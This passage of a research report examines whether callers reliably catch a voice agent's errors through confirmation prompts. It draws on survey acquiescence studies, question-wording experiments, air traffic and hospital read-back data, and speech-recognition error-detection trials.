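| 10% | 50% | 55% | 45% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 2.6% |

In the third row, callers without knowledge no longer lean toward saying yes. They catch a respectable share of errors, but they also refuse almost half of the right actions, and the actions they approve are hardly any safer. So a remedy for acquiescence does little for callers who can't judge the action. It is more useful when the agent asks whether it heard them correctly, since they know the answer and may be agreeing out of politeness or haste.

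Real callers can fall between experts and guessers. Someone who doesn't know the fare rules may still find it odd that an upgrade costs less than the original ticket. Such partial knowledge raises the catch rate more than the false refusal rate, so a yes is more informative than a guess.

### The argument over "don't know"

Letting respondents say that they don't know seems sensible if uninformed answers are worthless, and it clearly reduces pseudo-opinions. In the German survey, the "don't know" button lowered the chance of an opinion on an invented organisation by 35 to 39 percentage points.

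Krosnick and colleagues object that a "no opinion" option also gives people an acceptable way to avoid the effort of answering, even when they could answer. The higher rate of "no opinion" answers among telephone respondents fits this argument, since there is no reason they should know less.

Studies of invented laws can't settle whether surveys should offer a "don't know" option, because "don't know" is always the right answer about a law that doesn't exist, so offering it can only help. On real questions, the option may remove genuine opinions along with empty ones. Smith cites a 1978 American survey that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Offering "don't know" raised the share who chose it from 4.7% to 22.4%. Some of the additional people presumably had no position, while others had one but chose "don't know" because it was easier. The percentages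 don't show how many were in each group.

The answer "don't know" also has more than one meaning. In the American election studies of 1956 and 1960, interviewers distinguished people who had no opinion from people who had thought about the issue and answered "not sure, it depends". The second group made up 34% of those who took no side in 1956 and 41% in 1960. Smith adds that some people say "don't know" only to gain time while they think.

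Whether a voice agent should offer "I'm not sure" as an answer depends on what it is asking. A caller knows whether he said Newark, so offering the option there would mainly give him a way to avoid listening. Few callers know whether a fare permits a change, so offering it for that question would replace many uninformed approvals with honest answers. The agent must then do something useful with the answer, such as transferring the call to an employee who knows the rules, because callers will soon learn to say yes if it only repeats the question.

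### When the answer has consequences

The survey figures could overstate how often callers approve something they don't understand. Callers have more to lose than survey respondents, can ask questions, and may have the booking in front of them.

However, when Hill and Roberts paid some respondents for correct answers to factual questions, they found about as much acquiescence as before. The payments gave people a reason to try harder but no more information. The comparison with confirmation prompts is imperfect, because the fear of an expensive mistake is a stronger motive than a survey payment.

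Other differences could make callers more likely to approve. A respondent has no stake in the Public Affairs Act, whereas a caller has usually asked for the action himself and would have to give it up by saying no. He may also reasonably assume that the airline's agent knows the airline's rules. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a caller who always says yes will usually get a good result, but his confirmations won't catch any of the agent's errors.

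Higher stakes help if they lead callers to find out more. If they only make callers nervous, more callers will say no to both right and wrong actions, as in the third row of the table. A worried caller might ask, "Does my ticket allow that?" An employee with the fare rules could then correct a mistake. If the caller asks the voice agent, it will probably answer from the same misreading that led to its proposal.

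## Experiments on how a spoken question is worded

When a voice agent says "I'll book the 9 a.m. flight, okay?", it states what it will do and makes "yes" the only easy reply. Researchers have tested other wordings, mostly by asking randomly chosen groups the same question in different words. Each result suggests a different way to rewrite the flight prompt.

### Naming the answers

In 1981, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a well-known comparison of question wordings. They asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more responsible than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. They asked others whether they agreed that social conditions are more responsible. In another version, they stated both positions and asked people to choose.

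People who agree with any statement will blame individuals in the first group and social conditions in the second. The question that offers a choice has no statement to agree with, so they have to name one or the other.

Users asked to choose between options may still name one without thinking. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) point out in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* that if people acquiesce mainly when they have no opinion, a different format will only spread their responses across the options. Offering a choice improves accuracy only if the people who would have agreed automatically have a real answer to give.

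Saris and colleagues compared question wordings in telephone interviews around the 1998 Dutch election. Before the vote, half the respondents heard statements such as "It is important that many citizens vote in elections", and the other half heard the opposites, made by adding or removing "not". After the vote, interviewers asked everyone "How important is it?", with answers from "very important" to "very unimportant". The table gives the reliability of each version, meaning the share of the variation in answers that is not random error.

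| Topic | Named answers | Agree/disagree | Agree/disagree with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of many people voting | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Shame at not having voted | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

A question about whether people would admit to not voting had very low reliability in every version. The named answers also came last, after respondents had thought about the subject once.

That order can't explain a later result from the European Social Survey, where the named answers came first. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment, which ran in 14 countries. Interviewers asked how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and offered answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". Later, they asked one group whether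 they agreed that doctors "usually" do this, and another group whether they agreed that doctors "rarely" do. Respondents' actual opinions accounted for 74% of the variation in the named answers, 37% of the variation in responses to the "usually" statement and 20% for the "rarely" statement.

Saris and colleagues attribute the difference to an extra step in answering agree/disagree questions. Someone who hears "How often?" only has to judge how often, while someone who hears "Do you agree that doctors usually do?" must then convert that judgement into agreement or disagreement. Disagreement is also ambiguous. In the earlier paper's example, a man might reject the statement "I like my wife" because he loves her. Similarly, a caller who says no to the 9 a.m. flight may object to the hour, the date or the airport, or may not be ready to book.

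Negative wording also makes a question harder to answer. Saris and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people judging statements about numbers made errors on 35% of those with "not", such as "6 is not an even number", and on 2% of the others. In a 1918 study, people took 1.7 seconds to answer a plain question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with two. Designers should therefore avoid prompts such as "You don't want the later flight, do you?", especially since callers can't reread them.

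A prompt can name the possible answers, as in "Shall I book the 9 a.m. flight or the 11:30?" A caller who replies "yes" has obviously not followed the question, so the agent can ask again. But both options can contain the same mistake. If the caller said Tuesday and the agent heard Thursday, both flights are on the wrong day, and choosing between times draws the caller's attention away from the date.

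### Suggesting an answer or leaving it open

An open question avoids this problem because it contains no proposal to accept. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) measured the difference this makes in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. They ran cognitive interviews, in which researchers try out a draft questionnaire and ask people how they understood each question, for a survey on Latino health in Chicago. They randomly assigned respondents to one of two kinds of follow-up question and analysed 67 recordings.

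One draft question asked how important it is to judge people by their own actions and not by their families'. The interviewer then asked 41 respondents whether they had thought mainly about the judgements of strangers. This was a directive probe, a yes/no question that suggests an interpretation. The researchers chose interpretations that few people would reach unaided. The other 26 respondents heard an open probe, which asked who they had pictured doing the judging. Each man answered 30 such probes and each woman 33.

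| Response | Directive probe | Open probe |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| The unlikely interpretation and another one | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| A different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| A plain no | 41.6% | not applicable |

Overall, people accepted the unlikely interpretation 45% of the time when the interviewer suggested it, and volunteered it 23% of the time when the interviewer didn't. Because the probes were assigned at random, the two groups should have understood the questions in much the same way.

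These figures allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. If 23% of readings matched the suggestion and respondents said yes to all of those, the other 22 percentage points of acceptance came from the 77% that did not match. Respondents therefore caught about 71% of the false suggestions and accepted about 29%, even though the suggestions were about their own thoughts moments earlier, which they were best placed to know.

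The bias was much stronger among people without a bachelor's degree. They accepted 53% of the suggestions but volunteered the same interpretations only 21% of the time. Graduates accepted 31% of the suggestions and volunteered the interpretations 26% of the time. The same calculation gives a catch rate of about 60% for people without a degree and 93% for graduates, but these estimates come from few interviews. A confirmation prompt that works well in tests on a company's own engineers may therefore work much less well for its customers.

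People under 35 accepted suggestions somewhat more often than those aged 35 to 54. Conrad and colleagues had also expected Latino respondents to accept more suggestions, because earlier research links acquiescence to a cultural norm of being agreeable. They found no such effect, and Cuban Americans accepted fewer suggestions than non-Latino whites. These results fit laziness better than politeness as an explanation for acceptance, but the study had only ten non-Latino white respondents, and most Latino respondents were also comfortable in American culture.

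The comparison may exaggerate the bias, because recognising an idea is easier than recalling it. Someone who had briefly thought of strangers might say yes to the directive probe but not bother to mention them in reply to the open one. Conrad and colleagues doubt that people forgot their interpretation so quickly, but people can leave out a passing thought that they still remember.

The prompt could instead be an open question, "What time would you like to leave?", with the agent comparing the reply with the flight it was about to book. This takes longer and will irritate callers who have just given the time. Conrad and colleagues accept a yes/no question as a check on something the respondent has already said or implied, so "You said 9 a.m., is that right?" is reasonable if the caller did say it. A caller who asked for "something in the morning" and hears "I'll book the 9 a.m. flight, okay?"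 is closer to the respondents who heard about strangers.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

Yes/no questions can also invite a no. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, use the term "preference for agreement" for a regular pattern in how people speak, whatever they privately want. An answer that agrees with the question usually comes at once and in a word or two, while one that disagrees tends to come after a pause or a "well", often starts with partial agreement, and includes a reason: "Well, nine would be fine, it's just that I have to take my son to school."

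The delay warns the questioner that a refusal is coming and leaves time to change the question. A friend who asks "Nine o'clock, okay?" and hears silence will often add "or is that too early?", so that nobody has to say no. A voice agent that acts on the first "fine" could book the flight before the caller gets to the objection. It would be safer for the agent to wait for the end of the sentence and to ask what is wrong if the caller says "I guess so".

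The answer that counts as agreement depends on how the question is worded. English speakers say "I have some pain" but "I don't have any pain", so "some" fits a positive answer and "any" a negative one. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested whether this affects what patients tell their doctors. They recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients with acute complaints. Before the visit, each patient listed on a questionnaire what they wanted to discuss.

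Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. Then half of the doctors, chosen at random, asked "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" once the patient had described the main problem. The other half asked the same question with "something" in place of "anything". A concern counted as unmet if the patient had listed it and the visit did not deal with it.

Compared with the usual visits, asking with "something" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, while asking with "anything" was not statistically distinguishable from asking nothing. Neither question made visits longer. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, a summary of the trial. Nearly half of these patients who heard "anything"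 therefore gave an answer that contradicted their own list.

*Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018), a British trial, did not find the same effect. It assigned 21 general practitioners to ask about "any other concerns", to ask about "some other concerns", or to consult as usual. Patients discussed a similar number of concerns in all three groups. There was little room for improvement, because only nine patients in the whole comparison left without raising something they had planned to raise. In about half of the recordings made without either question, patients brought up further concerns unprompted. The British patients were also older, many had long-standing problems, and their visits were free. This feasibility study was too small to rule out a modest effect. "Are there some other concerns?" is also less natural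 English than "Is there something else?", which may have weakened the contrast.

Leydon and colleagues suspect that when the doctor asks matters more than whether the question uses "any" or "some". Other studies of American doctors support the broader point that patients respond to what they think the question is about. *Agenda-Setting Revisited* (Robinson, Tate and Heritage, 2016) examined 407 recorded visits and found that asking about "concerns" drew out further topics more often than asking about "questions". *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns* (Robinson and Heritage, 2016) found that asking for additional concerns steers patients away from problems the doctor has already diagnosed.

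On this evidence, "Is there anything else I can help you with?" is a poor way for a voice agent to discover errors. It encourages callers to say no, it usually comes after the booking, and callers will probably think it is about new requests. A better version is "I have you on the 9 a.m. flight. Is there something you'd like to change before I book it?" Here a yes stops the booking, so a caller who says yes automatically is delayed a few seconds rather than charged for the wrong flight. A mistake still gets through if the caller automatically says no, and a caller who says "Yes, that's fine" is approving the booking even though a yes is supposed to stop it.

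The patients in the American trial had just written down their other concerns, and "something" helped them say what they already had in mind. The word should also help callers who have noticed a mistake and are reluctant to mention it, but there is no reason to expect it to help callers who haven't noticed.

### The last option heard

Asking people to choose between two options removes the bias toward answering yes, but it introduces a bias toward the second option. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) combined 548 experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. The experiments averaged 853 respondents each. In every experiment, half of the respondents heard the two options in one order and half heard them in reverse.

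On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points when it came last. The shift toward the last option was statistically significant in 19% of the experiments, and a shift toward the first was significant in 2%. Holbrook and colleagues argue that this happens because hearing the second option interrupts people's thinking about the first, and the second is freshest in memory when the interviewer stops. In their account, people who want to save effort consider the second option, find a reason to accept it, and stop there.

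The size of this bias can be compared with that of acquiescence. Suppose a share *a* of people always pick the last option and a share *p* of the others prefer a given option. That option gets *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* when it comes last and (1 − *a*)*p* when it comes first. The difference is *a*, so the average result is equivalent to about 2% of people always choosing the last option. The corresponding figure for people who agree with anything was about 10%. The two averages come from different questions and different people, but they suggest that asking people to choose between options replaces a large bias with a smaller one.

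The share of people who answer carelessly may be higher than the smaller figure of 2%, because random choices cancel out in the comparison, as do equal leanings toward the first and last options.

The bias also depends on the question and the listener:

| Condition | Average shift toward the last option |
|---|---|
| Less than a high school education | 2.9 points |
| High school education | 2.6 points |
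| At least some college | 0.6 points |

Complicated questions produced larger shifts, mainly among people without a college education. The shift was about 1.9 points larger when the options were full sentences rather than single words. It also grew as interviews went on, but not within the first 20 questions, so fatigue should matter little on a short call. This evidence suggests that offering "the 9 a.m. or the 11:30" is fairly safe, while asking "Shall I upgrade you to economy and then move you to the nonstop, or leave the booking as it is and look for another connection?" is much riskier.

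The shift almost disappeared when the question began with what sounded like a complete open question and then gave the options, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Holbrook and colleagues think that some people begin to form an answer after the first sentence, before they hear any options. In recordings of a later survey, interviewers paused slightly longer at that point (0.38 seconds) than between the options of an ordinary either/or question (0.32 seconds), a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers add that this form may only divide careless respondents more evenly between the two options, without making people more careful.

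The flight prompt would then be "What time would you like to leave? There's a flight at 9 and one at 11:30." A caller with a time in mind can settle on it before the agent lists the flights.

Pollsters reverse the options for half of the sample so that order effects cancel out in the total. This doesn't help a voice agent's callers, because each traveller needs the right flight. If the agent puts its best guess last, careless callers will tend to accept it, even when it is wrong. If it puts its best guess first, they will tend to choose the alternative, which is usually the wrong flight. The agent should therefore confirm the chosen flight once more when a mistake would be expensive.

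### Why wording can't replace knowledge

The wordings differ mostly in what happens when a caller answers without thinking.

| Prompt | Likely automatic answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll book the 9 a.m. flight, okay?" | "Okay" | The agent books it, right or wrong |
| "Shall I book the 9 a.m. flight or the 11:30?" | "The 11:30" or "yes" | The agent books the last option or asks again |
| "Is there something you'd like to change before I book it?" | "Yes" or "no" | The agent asks what to change, or books it |
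| "What time would you like to leave?" | None that would do | The caller has to think, or the agent asks again |

Open questions protect best against a thoughtless yes, because callers can't answer them with yes. A choice between short options is next best, provided one of the options is right. Replacing "anything" with "something" is easy to try, but trials have had mixed results. None of these experiments involved people approving a real purchase, so the results are more useful for choosing safer wording than for estimating how many errors callers would catch.

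All of these improvements depend on the caller knowing the answer, as a traveller knows when he wants to leave. The customer with the basic-economy ticket from Newark doesn't know whether he is allowed to upgrade and then change his flight, and asking him "Shall I upgrade you first, or leave your ticket as it is?" won't tell him. He will choose the option that gets him onto the nonstop flight.

Saris and colleagues found this limit in their European survey. Besides asking how often doctors discuss treatments, they asked how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Named answers did not help with the second question. Respondents' opinions accounted for only 21% of the variation in their answers, compared with 48% when they agreed or disagreed that doctors "usually" do this and 20% when the statement said "rarely". The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is because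 patients can't know what their doctors leave out.

When callers know nothing about the rules, better wording changes only whether they guess yes or no. They refuse permitted and forbidden changes equally often, so the changes they approve break the rules at the same rate as the changes the agent proposes.

An open question can at least reveal that the caller doesn't know. Many callers would answer "Does your ticket allow this change?" with "I have no idea, does it?"

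## Read-back in air traffic control, hospitals and telephone booking systems

Read-back means repeating a message aloud so that the person who gave it can compare it with what they meant. It makes the best case for spoken confirmation because the person checking already knows the right answer. A controller who tells a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet only has to notice if the pilot repeats a different altitude, not judge an unfamiliar proposal. When a voice agent repeats a caller's request, the caller can check it in the same way.

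### The air traffic loop

An air traffic controller radios an instruction, such as a new altitude, speed, radio frequency or heading (compass direction). The pilot repeats it and gives the flight's call sign. The controller listens for a mismatch and repeats the instruction if they hear one. Aviation researchers call a wrong repetition a readback error, and the controller's failure to correct it a hearback error.

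US facilities record this traffic, so researchers can count both. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours of tape from eight centres that direct aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers 48 hours from eight facilities that direct aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. In both studies, former controllers and pilots went through the tapes and transcribed every error.

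| | Between airports (1993) | Near airports (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3,576 | 9,409 |
| Wrong read-backs | 27 | 81 |
| Corrected by the controller | 24 (89%) | 49 (60%) |
| Left uncorrected, per 1,000 instructions | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The 89% is based on only 27 errors, but chance does not easily explain such a large gap between the two studies. Cardosi cites other researchers who also found that controllers near airports corrected only about half of the wrong read-backs.

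So trained professionals who knew the right answer, and whose job was to listen for it, missed between a tenth and a half of the errors. Few errors got through mainly because pilots made them in less than 1% of instructions. A voice agent that got 5% of requests wrong would need much better listeners to let as few through. If its callers caught the same share of errors as the controllers near airports, about 20 wrong actions in every 1,000 proposals would still go ahead.

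Controllers caught some kinds of error more often than others. Near airports, they corrected 11 of 14 wrong altitudes and 16 of 21 wrong frequencies, but only 5 of 10 wrong speeds and 13 of 29 wrong headings. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that wrong altitudes and frequencies are easier to notice because controllers assign the same ones repeatedly. By the same reasoning, a traveller should notice an airport he never uses more readily than a departure time of 11:13 instead of 11:30.

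Controllers also tend to hear what they expect. One told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots, and the pilot read back "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading." The controller missed the swap, perhaps because he had just said both numbers. Another told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, heard "two thousand" in reply, and went on to give the local air pressure without correcting the altitude.

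Read-back can miss errors even when the controller listens well. Near airports, pilots repeated the whole instruction only 60% of the time and part of it 26% of the time, and a controller can't check what the pilot leaves out. One pilot read back the right frequency and then dialled the wrong one, much as some banking agents carried out a different action from the one the customer had approved. Cardosi also warns that some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back their best guess and count on the controller to correct it, when they should ask. A voice agent that reads back a guess in the same confident tone as everything else likewise relies on the caller to catch the mistake.

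### Telephoned test results

Hospitals borrowed the practice from aviation. When a test result is abnormal enough to need quick action, the laboratory phones the ward or the doctor. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) cited pilots' read-backs as a way to deal with misunderstood calls. That same year, the main US hospital accreditation body added read-back of critical results to its national safety goals, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*.

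Pathologists at Tygerberg Hospital in South Africa tried read-back for a month, asking everyone they phoned with a critical result to repeat the patient's name, the folder number and the result. They detected 51 errors in 472 calls, or 10.8%. Nearly two-thirds were in the folder number and only 6% in the name.

That is more than ten times the rate of wrong read-backs in the air traffic studies. Much of the difference probably comes from the folder number, an arbitrary string that the listener can't predict. Reservation numbers and order codes are also arbitrary, so a voice agent has good reason to read them back. Unlike the pathologist, however, a caller who recites an order code from memory may not have the correct one at hand.

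The 51 errors include only those the pathologists noticed. They show that read-back catches mistakes that would otherwise have gone into a patient's notes, but the catch rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many wrong repetitions the pathologists missed.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Telephone booking systems in the 1990s needed read-back because their software misheard callers so often. In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino describe two 1993 trials of an Italian train timetable service, in which the software recognised only 52% and 60% of callers' words correctly. They compared two ways of checking what the software had heard.

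One version used explicit confirmation, which means asking the caller whether the system understood correctly. In one example, the system asks five questions to settle two cities. A caller asks to go from Torino to Milano, but the software recognises "Trento" instead of "Torino". It asks, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" and the caller says no. It asks whether he wants to leave from Trento, and he says no again. It then asks where he wants to leave from, and he says Torino. Finally, it asks him to confirm Torino and Milano separately.

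The other version mostly used implicit confirmation, in which the system's next question includes what it understood and the caller must object if it is wrong. Suppose a caller asks to go from Milano to Roma and the software recognises "Merano" instead of "Milano". It asks, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The caller answers, "No, I want to leave from Milano in the evening," which corrects the city and supplies the time in one sentence. But if the caller answers only "in the evening", Merano remains the departure city.

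Every participant used both versions. Each cell gives the explicit version first.

| | 20 newcomers | 15 laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that got the right information | 77.6% / 51.0% | 96.6% / 83.3% |
| Average number of turns | 20 / 11 | 21 / 11 |
| Average length of call | 5:15 / 3:20 | 5:09 / 2:59 |
| Share of turns spent on corrections | 10% / 27% | 9.5% / 15% |

Explicit confirmation took nearly twice as many turns and succeeded more often, especially with newcomers. But the two versions also differed in other ways. The explicit one asked for a "yes" or "no", which the software could recognise more easily than a full sentence. It also offered extra information about each train, which lengthened the calls. The implicit one referred callers to a human operator after three failed requests to repeat. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in results was due to the type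 of confirmation.

Even with better speech recognition, implicit confirmation will still let a caller who isn't paying attention, or who would rather not interrupt, approve an error just by answering the system's next question. An explicit question at least requires him to say yes to the mistaken detail.

The same laboratory later built Dialogos, a timetable service. To test it on the public telephone network, Albesano, Baggia and colleagues (*Dialogos*) recruited 493 people from across Italy, who made 1,363 calls from homes, phone boxes, streets and cars. A call counted as a success if the system searched the timetable with the right departure city, destination, date and time. It also counted if the system failed to recognise the date or time and used a default, such as tomorrow. By this standard, 71.7% of calls succeeded, although the software recognised only 61% of words correctly. Excluding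 calls that failed because of what the evaluators called uncooperative users, 84.4% succeeded.

These evaluations measured whether the whole conversation reached the right result. They didn't report the catch rate, which is how often callers rejected a wrong city when the system read it out. The published categories also don't make clear whether a caller approving the wrong city counted as a system failure or a user failure. Leaving out the uncooperative users is a mistake when judging oversight, because a confirmation prompt has to work for them too.

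### When the system mishears the no

A caller can notice an error and still fail to stop it. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of TRAINS-95, a program that planned train routes with a user who could see them on a map. Sixteen students each attempted five tasks, some by voice and some by keyboard. They made about 44 of the 80 attempts by voice, and seven of those failed, or about one in six. None of the typed attempts failed.

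In three of the failures, the student misread what the system had done and ended the session believing the goals had been met. These students could see the routes on a screen, which a caller on the phone could not. In the other four, the system proposed an inefficient route, the student rejected it, and recognition errors turned the rejection into an acceptance. When the student then tried to improve the route, the system treated each correction as an extension and ran the train past its destination.

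Allen and colleagues report a conversation that shows how easily this happens. A user says, "No. Let's take the train from Detroit to Washington via Cincinnati," and the software recognises "no" as "now". The planner still infers from the train's position that the user wants a correction. It misses the word "Cincinnati", so it offers another route, which the user accepts.

If callers object to a share *d* of wrong actions and the system correctly recognises a share *r* of their objections, it stops *d* × *r* of the wrong actions. With *d* at 90% and *r* at 95%, that is 85.5%. TRAINS-95 misrecognised about 30% of words. Current recognisers do far better, but they can still miss "no", because it is short and callers often mumble it or say it in the middle of a longer sentence. An agent can guard against missed objections by asking again whenever the answer is anything but a clear yes and, after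 a correction, by saying what it is about to do.

### Finding errors by ear

Controllers and pathologists check a few values, but in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) tested how well ordinary people check whole sentences. They recruited 48 native English speakers online, and each read out 40 short phrases from Twitter, half of them containing an unusual word such as a name or an abbreviation. Google's speech recogniser transcribed each phrase, and a synthetic voice read the transcript back once. Participants then judged whether it matched what they had said and, if not, marked where the errors were.

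The playback came in four forms, two of which used the recogniser's confidence score, an estimate of how likely the transcript was to be right.

| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Normal speed, with a beep first when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

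Neither slowing every transcript nor adding the beep helped. Slowing only the doubtful transcripts gave the best result, but its advantage was statistically significant only when compared with slowing every transcript. Perhaps people listen harder when the pace changes but tire of speech that is always slow. An earlier experiment that Nowrin and Vertanen cite found that people caught more errors at 100 or 200 words a minute than at 300, so people would probably miss more errors if an agent talked very fast.

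The percentages in the table combine judgements of right and wrong transcripts, so they aren't catch rates. A closer measure is the share of errors that participants could locate, which was 49% across all four conditions. The share they noticed could be higher, because some participants may have noticed that a sentence was wrong without finding every error in it. Earlier studies by other researchers also found that people who could only listen missed at least half of the errors. In one of those studies, blind participants, who have far more practice with synthetic speech, identified 42% of the errors, and sighted participants identified 38%.

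People were worst at noticing words the recogniser had added. They located 62% of missing words and 49% of wrong ones, but only 2% of additions. In the paper's example, "I do recommend your book" comes back as "I really do command your book group." If bookings work the same way, callers will be more likely to miss something the agent added, such as travel insurance, than something it left out.

Between 86% and 94% of participants, depending on the condition, agreed that errors were easy to identify. They also looked for errors under better circumstances than most callers have, since they had just read the sentence from a screen, were probably somewhere quiet, and knew the experiment was about finding errors.

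### Asking only about the doubtful part

Since people miss so much when they listen to everything, an agent can instead ask only about the words it probably misheard. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that also estimates why it misheard. If noise drowned out a word, the system asks the speaker to repeat the word or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the word was unfamiliar, it asks what the word means or how to spell it.

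After up to three rounds of questions, the share of wrong words fell from 17.6% to 12.1% in noisy recordings of financial conference calls and from 6.1% to 4.7% in Indian-accented English. On clean recordings of people reading news aloud, asking questions worked no better than having a language model correct the transcript on its own. Questions are therefore worth the caller's time mainly when the sound itself causes the errors.

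In these tests, a language model played the speaker and answered in a clear synthetic voice. When Peng and colleagues made that voice imitate the original speakers' accents, about a third of the gain on accented speech disappeared, because the system misheard some of the answers too.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a system that asks a narrower question. While somebody is still speaking, it picks out a stretch of the transcript that a repetition would probably fix. It quotes the words on either side, such as "Yeah" and "pretty quick", and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model then puts the repeated words into the transcript. In recordings of meetings, this removed 23% of word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the repetition, and 16% when the researchers used the speaker's own words from a closer microphone. It interrupted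 speakers about five times per minute of speech, which is more than most callers would tolerate.

Like other open questions, a request to repeat avoids offering the speaker an error to confirm, but it can lead the system to change words it had transcribed correctly. In one example from Parashar and colleagues, the system correctly transcribed "There something like that" but still asked the speaker to repeat it, then heard "There's something like that" and changed the transcript to match. In another, the system asked about the second "menu" in "right click menu menu". The speaker repeated "menu", and the language model treated it as a duplicate and deleted it, although the speaker had said the word twice in the original phrase.

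Peng and colleagues found that clarification left up to about 1.2% of samples worse than before on two of their test sets and about 5.5% on a third, which consisted of podcasts, videos and audiobooks. These figures assume that the system received the speaker's answers without recognition errors, so the results could be worse in real conversations. In one failure, the speaker had said "We were dunzo", slang for being finished. The system asked about it and the simulated speaker spelled out D-U-N-Z-O, but the transcript ended up with the name "Zoe".

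An agent that changes a value after asking about it should therefore read the new value back. This adds a turn, but the caller has just said the word and is well placed to notice that "Zoe" is wrong.

Targeted questions also depend on the agent detecting when it may have misheard. On clean recordings, Peng and colleagues' detectors flagged 58% of the wrong words in financial calls and 39% in accented speech. When the detectors missed the errors in a sentence, the system asked no question and left the sentence uncorrected. This is a reason to read back values such as cities and amounts even when the recogniser's confidence is high.

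### When read-back works

For a read-back to catch an error, the listener has to know the right value beforehand and compare what he hears with what he meant. Controllers sometimes give the wrong altitude by mistake, the pilot repeats it accurately, and the controller approves it because it matches what he said. Aviation researchers call this a type II hearback error. A caller who says "Tuesday" when his meeting is on Thursday can approve the read-back for the same reason. He can still catch the error if he thinks about the meeting, but when the agent reads out a fare difference it has just calculated, he has no such knowledge to check it against.

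The content should also be limited to a few items. Near airports, pilots made errors in less than 1% of read-backs when an instruction had one to three pieces of information, in 1.5% when it had four and in 3.6% when it had five. The rate was lower for longer instructions, some of which pilots could predict. Between airports, instructions with five or more pieces accounted for 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. Cardosi recommends no more than four pieces in a message the pilot isn't expecting, and suggests splitting longer ones.

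These figures describe only the pilots who repeated the instructions, but checking several items at once is hard too. One controller gave a pilot an altitude, an air pressure setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back 300 knots and then a wrong pressure setting. The controller corrected the pressure, which he had heard last, but missed the speed error. A caller could make the same mistake when a voice agent reads out the route, date, time, number of passengers, price and card together. The agent could confirm the route and date first, then the price and card once the caller has agreed.

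Finally, someone must be responsible for correcting a wrong read-back. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* describes a pilot who leaves part of the departure procedure out of his read-back, which implies that he won't follow its turns and altitude limits. US air traffic rules require the controller to correct him. If the controller doesn't and the aircraft gets too close to another, the recording will show the missed error and investigators will blame the controller. Even with that duty, controllers miss errors when they are busy, because their attention has often moved on to the next instruction.

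Callers have a reason to object to a mistake, since they could end up on the wrong flight, but nobody has trained them to listen for errors or told them that catching them is up to the caller. An agent could tell them by saying, "I sometimes mishear dates, so please stop me if this is wrong." None of these studies tested such a warning. It would take a few seconds and at least make objecting feel like part of the call.

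Reading back the Newark customer's cities and travel date can meet most of these conditions. He knows the cities and the date, each takes a second to say, and the agent can ask about them separately. The read-back should catch many misheard requests, but judging by professional controllers' record, it will probably miss a fair number.

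## Cookie banners, security warnings and app permissions

Browsers and phones constantly ask people to approve things, and people often approve without reading, which is a common reason for doubting that confirmation prompts can work as a safety check. Even air traffic controllers, whose job is to listen, miss some wrong read-backs, and people have no such duty to read cookie banners. But people obey some security warnings most of the time, and the prompts they ignore fail for different reasons.

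### Habituation and consent fatigue

Habituation, the weakening response to a repeated signal, is a form of learning, as Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). The brain builds a model of what it has seen and responds less to later sights that match it. This happens without any decision to stop paying attention. The response partly recovers after a break, because the model fades.

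Consent fatigue means that people become less willing to decide as requests multiply. Someone can notice the tenth cookie banner of the morning, understand it, and still click "accept all" because weighing another list of advertisers isn't worth the trouble.

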